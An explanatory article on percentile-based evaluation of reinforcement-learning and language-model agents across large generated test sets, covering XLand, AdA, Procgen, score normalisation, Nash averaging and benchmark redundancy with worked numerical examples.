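# Percentile-based evaluation of agents across very large distributions of environments

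## Why one average is not enough for an agent tested on many environments

Percentile-based evaluation summarises how well an artificial agent performs across a large collection of environments. The evaluator runs the agent on each environment, sorts the scores from worst to best, and reports the scores at fixed positions in that order, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Test sets in that field have grown from a few dozen games to thousands of computer-generated ones, and an agent can have a high average score across thousands of games while failing completely on many of them. DeepMind gave the fullest description of the method in 2021, for an environment called XLand.

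### Agents, levels and returns

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to the next action, or to probabilities over next actions. A level, which many papers call a "task", is one concrete environment with its goal and starting conditions, such as a maze with a purple ball in a particular corner and a reward for touching it. An episode is one run through a level from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in that episode.

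An agent learns on one collection of levels, the training distribution, and the evaluator tests it on another, the test distribution. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this precise by attaching to each level a "context" c, for instance the random seed from which a program builds the level. The context settles everything about the level except which actions exist, and it stays constant throughout an episode. If p(c) is the probability of drawing context c at test time and R(π, c) is the expected return of policy π on that level, the agent's objective is

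J(π) = Σ p(c) · R(π, c), summed over the test contexts.

That is an average. It is part of the definitions, before anyone has considered what would make a good summary, and the survey acknowledges that the best evaluation metric is not clear.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) showed why it matters to test agents on held-out levels, which are kept out of training to test generalisation. Its benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates in practically unlimited supply. In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several in most games. Putting the levels in random order revealed that the agents had learned that particular sequence and almost nothing about the game in general. In another experiment, with training sets of 100 to 100,000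 levels, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on held-out levels as on the ones they had trained on.

### Two agents and a hundred levels

Suppose the evaluator has a good set of held-out levels and a score for each. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The k-th percentile generalises the median. It is the score k% of the way up the sorted list, so about (100 − k)% of levels have scores at least that high. Statisticians have several conventions for calculating percentiles from a finite list. With 100 levels, the simplest convention is enough: the 10th percentile is the 10th lowest score, and the median is the 50th lowest.

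Two hypothetical agents are tested on 100 held-out levels. Each score is the agent's return divided by a reference return for the same level, so 0 means no reward and 1 means the agent matched the reference. Agent A scores 0 on 15 levels and 0.9 on the other 85. Agent B scores 0.5 on the same 15 levels and 0.75 on the other 85.

| | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
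| Agent A | 0.765 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent B | 0.7125 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A has a higher mean, median and 90th percentile than B, but B has a much higher 10th percentile. Someone who compares only the means will pick A and may never find out that it scores zero on 15 levels. Comparing medians instead does not help, because the median is the 50th lowest score and would stay the same even if the 49 scores below it were all zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) makes the same point about benchmarks where an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks.

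These figures are all correct. If the agent's future work consisted of hard and easy levels in the ratio 15 to 85, and a point of score were worth the same on both, A would collect more. But which agent has the higher mean depends on that ratio. If f is the share of hard levels, A's mean is 0.9(1 − f) and B's is 0.75 − 0.25f, and the two are equal at f = 3/13, or about 23%. If the test set had 24 hard levels instead of 15, B would have the higher mean, 0.69 to 0.684, though neither agent had changed. Percentiles also depend on the ratio. With nine hard levels, A's 10th percentile rises from 0 to 0.9. Whichever summary the evaluator uses, somebody has to decide how many levels of each kind go into the test.

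### From a shelf of Atari games to generated levels

Researchers began averaging scores when levels were few and fixed. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced a common interface to Atari 2600 games, tuned their own methods on five games and tested them on 50 others. The agent still learned each test game by playing it, but the researchers did not adjust their methods for those games. They reported averages and medians of normalised scores, and noticed that a single game, Zaxxon, was the only reason one method's average looked far superior. They also plotted the fraction of games on which each method reached a given score or better, which holds the same information as the scores at every percentile, so percentile-based evaluation is hardly new. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that later Atari agents achieved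 very high averages while learning nothing in some games. Procgen replaced fixed games with generated levels but kept the mean. In 2021, XLand generated goals as well as terrain and used percentiles as the main measure. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) followed with the agent AdA and a still larger space of more than 10^40 possible levels. It reports AdA's results mostly as a median and a 20th percentile over 1,000 held-out levels.

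Cobbe and colleagues kept the mean because they designed their 16 games to be of similar difficulty, so that no small subset would dominate, and scaled returns to lie roughly between 0 and 1. They argued that under those conditions the mean gives a better signal than the median and outliers are not a concern. This argument is sound for averaging across games but weaker for averaging across levels within one game, because they also say that the difficulty of individual levels varies a great deal.

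Single averages remain common. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent that follows instructions in commercial video games, and compares it with its predecessor and with humans by the share of tasks completed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports 65% for the new agent, 31% for the old one and 71% for humans. The 65% does not show whether the failures were spread across all the games or concentrated in two or three. Procgen studies also still report averages. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) gives a mean normalised held-out score of 0.19 for its shorter training runs, but it also lists four games on which the score lies between −0.02 and 0.14.

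### XLand

Averaging was most problematic in XLand, the environment used in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021). Each XLand level combines a world, a game and a set of other players. The world is a program-generated 3D landscape of floors and ramps, with starting positions for the players and for some movable objects (cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow). The agent sees the world in first person, can pick up objects, and carries one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player from the world for three seconds.

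The game gives each player a goal, and players do not see one another's goals. Every goal combines yes-or-no statements about the physical state: one thing is near another, or on it, or holding it, or seeing it, or is not. Statements joined by "and" make an option, and options joined by "or" make a goal. "Hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow cube, or see the opponent" is a goal with two options. If φᵢⱼ stands for the j-th statement in the i-th option, with value 1 when true and 0 when false, then the reward at any moment is

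r = maxᵢ ( minⱼ φᵢⱼ ),

which is 1 when every statement in at least one option holds, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes at normal speed. Leaving aside the discount that the training algorithm applies to later rewards, the return is the number of steps, out of 900, during which the goal is satisfied.

Familiar games fit this scheme easily. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen, so exactly one of them earns a reward at every step. Most games in the space have never been named. With three options per goal, three statements per option and about 200 statements to choose from, Stooke and colleagues calculate that more than 10^37 different two-player games are possible. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts, and any game can take place in many worlds and against many kinds of opponent.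 By comparison, DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the last round of training learned from 3.4 million distinct levels.

### What goes wrong with the average, and with the worst case

Levels this varied have very different maximum returns. If the goal is to be near a purple sphere and the player starts beside it, standing still gives a return close to 900. If the sphere is hidden on the far side of the map, the best possible return drops by the reward missed during the search. It may drop much further if there is also an opponent who wants the sphere somewhere else. An average of raw returns therefore mostly reflects performance on levels where high returns are possible. Dividing each return by a reference return for its level corrects most of this imbalance.

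Stooke and colleagues argue that averaging would fail even if the scaling were perfect, because an agent can fail completely on some kinds of level and barely lower its average if those kinds make up a small part of a large set. Agent A is a mild case, with 1,500 zeros among 100,000 levels that would lower its mean by about a hundredth of a point. XLand also has no true test distribution, since there is no real-world population of levels that the agent will eventually face. The generator and whoever sampled it therefore determine the weight of each kind of level in the average. DeepMind adds that an average treats all levels as equally interesting, which generated levels need not be. A percentile also counts every level once, so the objection that distinguishes the two measures is the dilution of rare failures.

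Researchers who agree that a plain average is not enough propose different solutions. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, which Stooke and colleagues cite on this point, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) keep an average but reweight it with a game-theoretic method they call Nash averaging, so that adding redundant or easy tasks does not bias the result. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, which presents an open-source grid-world version of XLand, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) say that easy tasks dominate the average and recommend comparing algorithms by the 20th percentile.

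A stricter option is to report only the worst score, which guarantees that the agent's average over any mixture of the tested levels is at least that high. In the example, the worst score is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. But if even one level is impossible, every agent's worst score is 0, however much the agent improves on the others. Generators do produce such levels. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable, so some may not be, and DeepMind found a handful of XLand test levels that humans could not solve either. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) scores each policy by its minimum over a number of random seeds, partly so that one lucky starting position cannot inflate the result, but its designers took care that their generators never produce an unwinnable scene. A low percentile is less sensitive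 to impossible levels. With 100 levels, the 10th lowest score can still rise when as many as nine of them are impossible.

### Three aims

Stooke and colleagues wanted a "generally capable" agent. They do not define the term strictly, but they list what it should involve. The agent should fail catastrophically on as few levels as possible and be competent on as many as possible, and broad ability should count for more than narrow skill. Failing "catastrophically" here means only that the agent never collects any reward on the level. They add that no single number can express these aims, because the aims do not rank every pair of agents.

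Agents A and B show how that can happen. B does better on catastrophic failures, with none to A's 15. Which agent is more competent depends on the threshold for competence. If the threshold is a score of 0.5, B is competent on all 100 levels and A on 85. At 0.7 they tie at 85 each. At 0.8 A is still competent on 85 levels and B on none. The preference for breadth points towards B, though an agent that does very well on 85 of 100 levels is hardly a narrow specialist. XLand treats competence as a matter of degree, measured by the fraction of the reference score that the agent reaches on each level, and sets no such threshold.

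## Choosing the held-out levels and putting their scores on one scale

Before reporting a percentile, an evaluator has to choose which levels go into the test set and which reference return converts each raw return into a fraction. Either choice can change the 10th percentile substantially, even if the agent stays the same.

### Why a uniform sample misses rare kinds of level

The simplest way to build a test set is to run the level generator a few thousand times and keep every level. This sample represents the generator's output fairly, but it may miss very rare kinds of level. If a kind makes up a share p of the output, a sample of n levels contains no example of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a kind that turns up once in 10,000 levels, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The agent could then fail on every level of that kind without changing any percentile.

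In XLand, the rare kinds include games that most people would want in the test. Stooke and colleagues describe each game by two numbers, competitiveness and balance. They calculate competitiveness by taking every combination of true and false statements in which at least one player earns reward, and finding the share in which another player earns none. Hide and seek scores 1, and a game in which both players have the same goal scores 0. Balance measures whether the players' goals are about equally hard. It is the highest cooperativeness (one minus competitiveness) that recolouring the objects in the goals can produce, on the assumption that colour doesn't affect difficulty. Hide and seek has a balance of only 1/3, while a one-cube version of capture the flag scores 1 on both measures.

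A naive generator picks six statements at random and combines them at random into goals with up to three options. When Stooke and colleagues generated 1,000 games this way, extreme values of competitiveness and balance never appeared, and the two measures were strongly correlated. No game was both fully competitive and fully balanced, so the test set would have contained no games like capture the flag.

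### How DeepMind built the XLand test set

Stooke and colleagues therefore restricted the test to a smaller part of XLand and skewed the sampling to evenly cover the features they cared about.

For the games, they divided competitiveness and balance into a grid of buckets, some of which hold only extreme values, and put the same number of games in each. Within each bucket, they spread the games evenly over the number of options and the number of statements. They limited each goal to three options of at most three statements each, and each game to six different statements, so that a person can understand the game quickly. They dropped trivial games, where every policy is optimal because the agent's goal is either always or never satisfied.

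To fill the rare buckets, a search starts from a random game, tries small changes to one player's goal, such as negating a statement or copying an option from the other player, and keeps the change that brings the game closest to the target values. Some targets are unreachable. For example, no game with one option and one statement has a competitiveness of 0.25 and a balance of 0.75.

To get worlds ranging from simple to complicated, the team trained a separate agent on a single goal, being near a yellow cube, starting in an open room. At intervals they mutated one of the training worlds and let the agent play the new world for 100 episodes. They added it to the training set if the agent earned reward in at least one episode but in fewer than half. As the agent improved, easy worlds stopped qualifying, so worlds added later are generally more complex. The team sampled test worlds evenly by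 time of entry to cover the whole range. They then added worlds with features that had rarely come up, such as a single central island or a door-like bottleneck between two areas.

The last part of a test level is the other players, for which Stooke and colleagues used seven fixed policies. One never moves, another acts at random, and the rest are agents from earlier in the project that had trained on simpler versions of the test space or on parts of it. Each of 1,678 combinations of world and game appears with all seven policies, which makes 11,746 test levels. That figure somewhat overstates the variety, since levels with the same world and game differ only in the co-player.

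A fully competitive game, which the naive generator almost never produces, thus has as much weight in this test set as a common type of game. This choice is sensible for a test of general ability, but it affects how the percentiles should be interpreted. A 10th percentile on the XLand test set describes performance over a space that its designers laid out evenly, not how often the agent would do badly on games sampled directly from the generator.

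The test levels also have to be new to the agent. XLand generates training levels continuously, and the system rejects any training game that matches a test game, even if they match only after recolouring. Without the recolouring rule, an agent could train on "hold the yellow sphere" and then be tested for generalisation on "hold the purple sphere". The system also rejects training worlds that match test worlds. A training game that differs from a test game by one statement is apparently still allowed, because the rule covers only games that are the same up to colour.

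Another drawback of generated levels is that a person looking at a success often cannot tell what the level required. The team therefore wrote 42 levels by hand and kept them out of all training. They include capture the flag, hide and seek and king of the hill, along with physical puzzles such as stopping a ball from rolling down a slope. Many of these levels would be extremely rare in a sample from the test set, and some could not occur in it.

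### AdA's thousand levels

DeepMind took the opposite approach to the test set for its next agent of this kind, AdA. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports results on 1,000 levels from the same distribution as the training levels, which came from a pool of up to 25 billion. Levels in this version of XLand have "production rules", which make certain objects vanish and others appear when a condition holds, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. The generator picks a goal and then a chain of one to four rules that the player has to trigger in order, with each length equally likely. It also adds as many as ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules that can make the level unwinnable. For the test set, the team used world layouts that the agent had not seen and discarded any game that also occurred in training.

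This makes AdA's percentiles easier to interpret than XLand's. The 1,000 levels are a sample from a single distribution, so the 20th percentile of the sample estimates the 20th percentile of the whole. However, rare kinds of level hardly affect the result. For example, one of the 58 hand-written levels that accompany the test set, Spacer Tool, requires the player to use one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. Humans could solve the level and AdA could not, but this weakness would not show up in a 20th percentile over 1,000 sampled levels.

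### A percentile belongs to its test set

Agents A and B from the earlier example show how much the results depend on which levels are sampled. Of the 100 levels, A scores 0 on the 15 hard ones and 0.9 on the rest, while B scores 0.5 on the hard ones and 0.75 on the rest. Suppose the evaluator adds 60 near-copies of the easy levels, perhaps the same mazes with different wallpaper, and each agent scores the same on the copies as on the originals.

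| | Mean, 100 levels | Mean, 160 levels | 10th percentile, 100 levels | 10th percentile, 160 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.765 | 0.816 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Agent B | 0.7125 | 0.727 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With 160 levels, the 10th percentile is the 16th lowest score, but only 15 levels are hard, so A's 10th percentile jumps from 0 to 0.9 and overtakes B's. Neither mean moves by much more than 0.05. The jump is large because the scores fall into two clumps, and a smoother spread would give a smaller jump. But extra levels on which an agent does well can raise its low percentiles and never lower them, and it is easy to add such levels by accident when a program generates the levels.

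The usual argument for reporting a low percentile, that it keeps failures from being diluted, holds for the kth percentile only while failures make up more than k% of the test set. If someone adds enough easy levels to push failures below k%, the percentile becomes a worse measure than the mean, which still includes the zero scores from those failures.

### Removing redundant levels, and its cost

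In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues centred their critique of evaluation on redundancy. Tasks that look different may test the same skill, and over-representing that skill biases the result in a way that can be detected only afterwards. They propose a requirement that adding a redundant copy of a task or an agent should not change the result. Plain averages fail this requirement. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, also fail because an evaluator can inflate an agent's rating by adding many copies of an opponent that it beats. The table shows that percentiles fail it too.

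Their alternative, Nash averaging, treats the evaluation as a game between two players. One picks agents and wants high scores, and the other picks levels and wants low ones. At equilibrium the level-picker chooses a mixture of levels (the most evenly spread one, if there are several), and each agent's rating is its average score on that mixture. Both A and B score lower on the hard levels than on the easy ones, so the level-picker uses only hard levels, and the ratings are 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Adding 60 easy copies doesn't change these ratings, and neither does adding copies of hard levels, because they share the weight that the originals had. On Atari results, Balduzzi and colleagues found that human performance ties with the best agents under this method, and they took this to suggest that agents had not yet surpassed human play.

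But 85 of the 100 levels now have no influence on the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the general objection that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is a lot of data. It adds that, because the method is invariant to copies, the evaluator cannot give important tasks more weight. This is a serious problem for anyone who has deliberately included many levels of one kind because that kind matters.

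The mathematical guarantee covers only exact clones, but generated levels are usually near-copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested equilibrium-based ratings of language models on near-copies. It added up to 1,000 redundant prompts on which one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro does badly, with a little random noise in the results so that no two were identical. The equilibrium ratings worsened only gradually, while the Elo ratings became more skewed with each addition.

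XLand deals with redundancy more crudely, by using buckets to fix how many games of each type the test set contains. This prevents many variants of an easy game from dominating the test set, but it works only for the features that define the buckets. Two games that differ in competitiveness but demand the same skill still count separately.

Redundancy is common in language-model benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard v2 scores models on six benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed the scores of 4,576 models and concluded that the six together provide about 1.7 independent signals. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro loses almost no information. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures the redundancy of individual test items by the average similarity of each item's text to that of every other item, and by whether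 the items rank models in the same way. It finds high overlap on both measures in many benchmarks. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) covers 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world and predicts each benchmark's scores from the other 11. Some are highly predictable and others hardly at all, though the audit notes that noisy scores can also make a benchmark hard to predict.

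These methods could help an evaluator remove levels from a set before computing percentiles, but they need care because correlations measured on past agents may not hold for a new one. Even if every past agent did equally well on two groups of levels, the next agent may do well on one and fail on the other, and a low percentile is meant to reveal such failures.

### Generated test sets for language-model agents

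Most generated tests for language-model agents start from existing tasks and alter them. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes several. AutoEvoEval applies predefined edits to existing questions, EvoCodeBench periodically adds new programming tasks, and TRACE uses an agent's exploration to turn web-search tasks into harder ones. None of these draws its tasks uniformly from a defined space, and in that respect they resemble XLand's test set more than AdA's.

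Wang and colleagues' system, CUA-SEE, generates tasks for agents that operate ordinary desktop software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It starts from OSWorld, a set of hand-written tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Wang and colleagues listed the features of those programs in a taxonomy and found that OSWorld's tasks exercise less than 20% of it. CUA-SEE rewrites the tasks over several rounds, and each new batch must be measurably harder and use operations that earlier tasks did not. A shared register of covered operations prevents the system from counting the same feature as new twice. The system discards any task that would need more than 85% of the steps an agent is allowed. After four rounds, the tasks covered 3.65 times as many distinct operations as at the start, but still only 27.5% of the taxonomy's feature categories.

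The average score of one agent, Kimi-K2.6, fell from 89.0 on the original tasks to 53.6 on the fourth-round tasks. Part of that drop comes from a change in scoring, because the original tasks used OSWorld's own checking programs and the later ones used new checkers that give partial credit. Across only the rounds that used the new checkers, the score fell from 64.8 to 53.6.

CUA-SEE chooses its new tasks partly based on how three agents performed on the old ones, which could make the test unfairly hard for those three. The results do not suggest that it did, since their scores fell by 11 to 17 points between the first and fourth rounds, while the scores of two agents not used in the selection fell by 12 and 13. This kind of selection still makes the distribution depend on what a particular group of agents could do at a particular time. The same is true of XLand, whose worlds were selected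 based on how often one agent found a yellow cube.

### Why returns need a common scale

When levels have different maximum returns, using raw returns distorts the ranking of levels as well as the average. Suppose the best possible return is 60 on one level, where the agent gets 55, and 880 on another, where it gets 300. The agent's result on the first level is worse by raw return but better as a fraction of the best possible return (0.92 versus 0.34). The levels in the bottom 10% by raw return would therefore mostly be those where little reward is available, whether or not the agent played them well.

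The ideal reference would be the return of an optimal policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that nobody knows such a policy for an XLand level, let alone a single policy that is optimal across the whole space. They simplify the problem by calculating a separate normaliser for each game and by replacing the optimal return with the best return that any known agents can achieve.

### XLand's normalised score

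Computing the score for policy π on goal g takes three steps. Π is the set of known agents, which supplies both the co-players and the reference, and R is the agent's return.

perf(π | g, Π) = min over co-players and their goals of [ the average of R over worlds ]

norm(g | Π) = max over policies in Π, or mixtures of them, of perf(policy | g, Π)

normalised score = perf(π | g, Π) / norm(g | Π)

The evaluator averages the agent's return over worlds for each combination of co-players and co-player goals. The lowest of these averages is the agent's performance on the goal. The evaluator then divides this by the highest performance that any known agent, or mixture of known agents, achieves under the same rule.

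A small invented example has three worlds and two possible co-players, one that stands still and one that competes for the same object.

| Agent's return | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle co-player | 800 | 700 | 600 | 700 |
| Rival co-player | 450 | 450 | 0 | 300 |

The lower average is 300, so perf is 300. If the best known mixture of agents achieves 400, the normalised score is 0.75.

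In this example the agent earned nothing in the third world against the rival, yet its score of 0.75 is the same as that of an agent with a return of 300 in all three worlds. The formula takes the worst case over co-players but an average over worlds, so a failure specific to one layout can be hidden before the percentiles are calculated. Stooke and colleagues gave up the plain average because of the same dilution on a larger scale. How much is hidden depends on how many worlds each goal appears in. An evaluator worried about layouts can avoid the problem by scoring every combination of world and game separately, but this requires many more reference returns.

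The normaliser allows mixtures of agents because a single agent may be easy to counter. One XLand game works like rock, paper, scissors. A player earns reward for holding a sphere unless the opponent is holding the colour that beats it. Suppose one known agent scores 600 against the first co-player and 0 against the second, and another known agent scores 0 and 600. Each agent's worst-case score is 0, which can't be used as a divisor. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose between the agents would give an average score of 300 against either co-player, so the normaliser is 300. Game theorists call this the Nash value of the game, since neither side can improve on it by changing its own mixture.

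### Scores above 100%

By this definition, no agent in the reference set can score more than 1, because the normaliser is the highest performance achieved within the set, but an agent outside the set can. Stooke and colleagues kept the test set's co-players and reference agents fixed while they trained five successive generations of new agents. The final agent had a median normalised score of 112%, which means that on half of the test goals it did at least 1.12 times as well as the best mixture of the older agents. A score above 100% does not mean that the agent beat the optimal policy, and it does not show how much better an agent could have done.

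For a second set of levels, which they used to steer training, they added the best new agent to the reference set after each generation, which raised the standard. An agent that earns 300 on a goal where the reference is also 300 scores 1. If the next generation produces an agent that earns 400, the first agent's score drops to 0.75, although it plays as before. Updating the reference keeps scores from saturating but makes scores from different generations incomparable. The test set's fixed reference keeps generations comparable, but its scores can rise above 100%.

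### Other normalisers

To set AdA's normaliser, the team trained a copy of AdA further on the test levels. AdA plays each level several times in a row and remembers earlier attempts, so they recorded the copy's reward in the last attempt for various numbers of attempts up to 13, and used the highest figure. This represents what an agent of this type could earn on the level with unlimited practice. Scores can still exceed 1 because of noise or because the agent being tested is better than the copy.

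This reference sets a high standard wherever practice helps. It is less reliable when the agent's type of network or training makes the solution impossible to find, because the copy will then fail too. A human score would be a safer reference on a level like Spacer Tool, which humans can solve.

Atari researchers have long used human scores in this way. A human-normalised score is usually

(agent's score − random policy's score) / (human's score − random policy's score),

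which is 0 for random play and 1 for play at the human's level. It has an obvious meaning, but it depends on who the human was and under what conditions they played, and it becomes unstable on games where the human barely beats the random policy. Collecting human scores for thousands of generated levels would also be expensive. The AdA team compared their agent with people on only 30 hand-written levels, and the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The team therefore also published a version in which they divided AdA's scores by AdA's best and the humans' scores by the humans' best. This removes the effect of the lag, and with it any information about who was better. What remains is a comparison of how quickly each approached its own best result.

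A recent measure for language-model agents has the same form. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents scientific tasks for which a published specialist model exists, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. The agent has to find the specialist model and write the code to run it. Its result is the share of the gap it closes between the language model on its own and the specialist:

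gap closed = (S − B) / (R − B),

where S is the agent's score, B the language model's score without any tools, and R the specialist's. The formula applies only when the specialist is better than the language model. One of their four tasks, a set of astronomy questions, breaks that condition, with B = 0.967 and R = 0.671. The agents averaged 0.685 there, much worse than the language model alone, and the formula would have given them 0.95.

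Even where the formula applies, the lower reference can distort the result. The redshift task scores predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average redshift for every galaxy. The language model alone had an R² of −2.701, the specialist had 0.753, and the agents averaged −0.109. The agents therefore closed 75% of the gap on average, but predicting the average redshift every time would have closed 78%. Wiedmann and colleagues guard against this with a separate hurdle, which a run clears only if it beats the trivial score by a set margin. On the gap-closed scale, the redshift task looks fairly similar to a DNA sequence classification task, where the language model alone scored almost exactly 0 and the agents closed 84% of the gap. However, 53.8% of completed runs failed the hurdle on the redshift task, compared with only 0.5% on the DNA task.

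Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs that produce no result. XLand episodes have a fixed length, so every run has a return. In Wiedmann and colleagues' tests, an agent that runs out of time before submitting an answer gets no score. This happened in 38% of runs on the task of predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average, but that average covers only the runs that finished. If the unfinished runs counted as zeros, the 10th and 30th percentiles on that task would both be no higher than 0.

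### A reference that is too low on hard levels

A reference return distorts a low percentile most when it is too low on the levels where the agent does badly. Suppose a test set has 80 easy levels, where the best possible return is 800 and the agent gets 640, and 20 hard levels, where the best possible return is 400 and the agent gets 80. The known agents have mastered the easy levels, so the reference there is correct. On the hard levels, their best return may be well below 400, which would make the reference too low.

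| Reference return on hard levels | Score on hard levels | 10th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (the true optimum) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

With the correct reference, the 10th percentile is 0.2, which shows that the agent does badly on part of the test. With a reference of 100, the scores no longer show this weakness. With a reference of 50, the hard levels move from the bottom of the order to the top, so the 10th percentile comes from the easy levels. The wrong reference distorts both measures, but the error is more serious for the 10th percentile, which was meant to reveal this weakness and instead quadruples.

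This is most likely to happen on hard levels, where weak reference agents are by definition far from the optimum. It may have happened in XLand. Stooke and colleagues found that their final agent's normalised scores were higher on more competitive games and on goals with many statements, and concluded that their training had brought the biggest improvements in the most challenging parts of the space. They may be right, but some of the reference agents had trained only on simpler games, for example on goals with a single statement. A weak reference would produce the same pattern, so the normalised scores alone cannot separate the two explanations.

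The agent's scores can also come out slightly too low. This tends to happen when the reference is the highest of several noisy results, as in AdA's case, because the highest result is likely to be a little too high. This error is usually less worrying than inflated scores, since it makes the agent look worse than it is.

XLand allows a check on both errors because no return can exceed 900, the number of steps in an episode. Stooke and colleagues report an average return of 585 on the hand-written levels and note that this is at least 65% of what an optimal policy would get. Similarly, on a single level, the agent's true fraction of the optimum lies between its return divided by 900 and its return divided by the best return anyone has achieved. In the last example, this range is 0.71 to 0.8 for the easy levels and 0.09 to 0.8 for the hard levels with a reference of 100. The second range is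 too wide for a reader to rely on the 0.8.

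## Reading the percentile curve and comparing two agents

Reading off every percentile of the normalised scores, instead of one or two, gives the percentile curve. If the sorted scores on n levels are s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, then for each whole number k from 0 to 100

perc[k] = sᵢ, where i is kn/100 rounded up (and i = 1 when k = 0).

The curve never falls as k rises. It does not show which level produced each score, and this limits what we can conclude from comparing two curves.

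### What each part of the curve shows

The 0th percentile is the score on the agent's worst level. In a large generated test set, this score is usually zero because some levels are impossible. The curve then stays at zero over the lowest percentiles, and the point where it rises above zero shows the agent's participation, which is the share of levels on which it gets any reward. If k is the smallest percentile with a positive score, the agent earns reward on at least (100 − k)% of levels. Agent A from the earlier example has 15 zeros among its 100 scores, so k is 16. The lower bound on its participation is therefore 84%, and the actual share is 85%.

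The 10th percentile describes the weak end of the agent's range, since the agent scores at least that high on about nine levels in ten. The 50th describes typical competence. The 90th describes peak skill, since the agent scores at least that high on only about one level in ten.

Two of XLand's five generations of agents show why one point on the curve is not enough. The agent that Stooke and colleagues selected from the second generation, which was trained with a reward for exploration, participated in 91% of test levels, with a 10th percentile of 0.23 and a median of 0.79. The final agent participated in 95%, with a 10th percentile of 0.82 and a median of 1.12. Participation rose by four points while the 10th percentile more than tripled, so the earlier agent's main weakness was on levels where it scored above zero but low. The final agent's curve is steep at the bottom. It rises from zero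 at about the 5th percentile to 0.82 at the 10th, so only about one level in twenty has a score in between.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* usually reports AdA's performance as a single low percentile, the 20th. It explains that a 20th percentile of 0.5 guarantees a score of at least 0.5 on 80% of levels. The paper uses this measure instead of an average because it rewards wide coverage over better scores on a few outlying levels, and reports that the results hold for a range of percentiles. Larger networks raised both the median and the 20th percentile, but the effect was particularly strong at the 20th. The paper concludes that larger models adapt to a broader range of levels, which the median alone would have shown less clearly.

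Some papers use "percentile" differently. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes percentiles over training runs. One example trains an agent 50 times with the same algorithm and different random seeds, then shows the range that covers 90% of the resulting agents. A low percentile there means an unlucky training run, while in XLand it means a level that one particular trained agent plays badly. A reader who sees "10th percentile" in a reinforcement learning paper has to check which is meant.

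### XLand's 51 numbers and the missing upper half

XLand's full description of an agent is 51 numbers, the percentiles from 0 to 50. Stooke and colleagues discard everything above the median because they want an agent of broad ability to beat a narrow expert. Three more hypothetical agents, again on 100 levels, show how the cutoff achieves this and what its drawbacks are.

| | Scores | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
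|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 1 on 40 levels, 0 on 60 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent D | 0.3 on all 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Agent E | 1 on 50 levels, 0.3 on 50 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

C is an expert on fewer than half of the levels and useless on the rest. On the full curve, C scores higher than D from the 61st percentile up and lower than D below that, so neither is better at every percentile. If we compare only percentiles 0 to 50, D scores higher at all 51 points and counts as the better agent, despite its lower mean. But D and E have identical lower halves, so these percentiles don't distinguish them, even though nobody would choose D over E.

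In practice, XLand's training system used even less of the curve, comparing agents only at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.

### Who reports a 90th percentile

XLand's measure therefore does not use the 90th percentile. The paper's breakdown of the final agent's scores by type of level marks the 75th percentile and the maximum for each type, but only as description.

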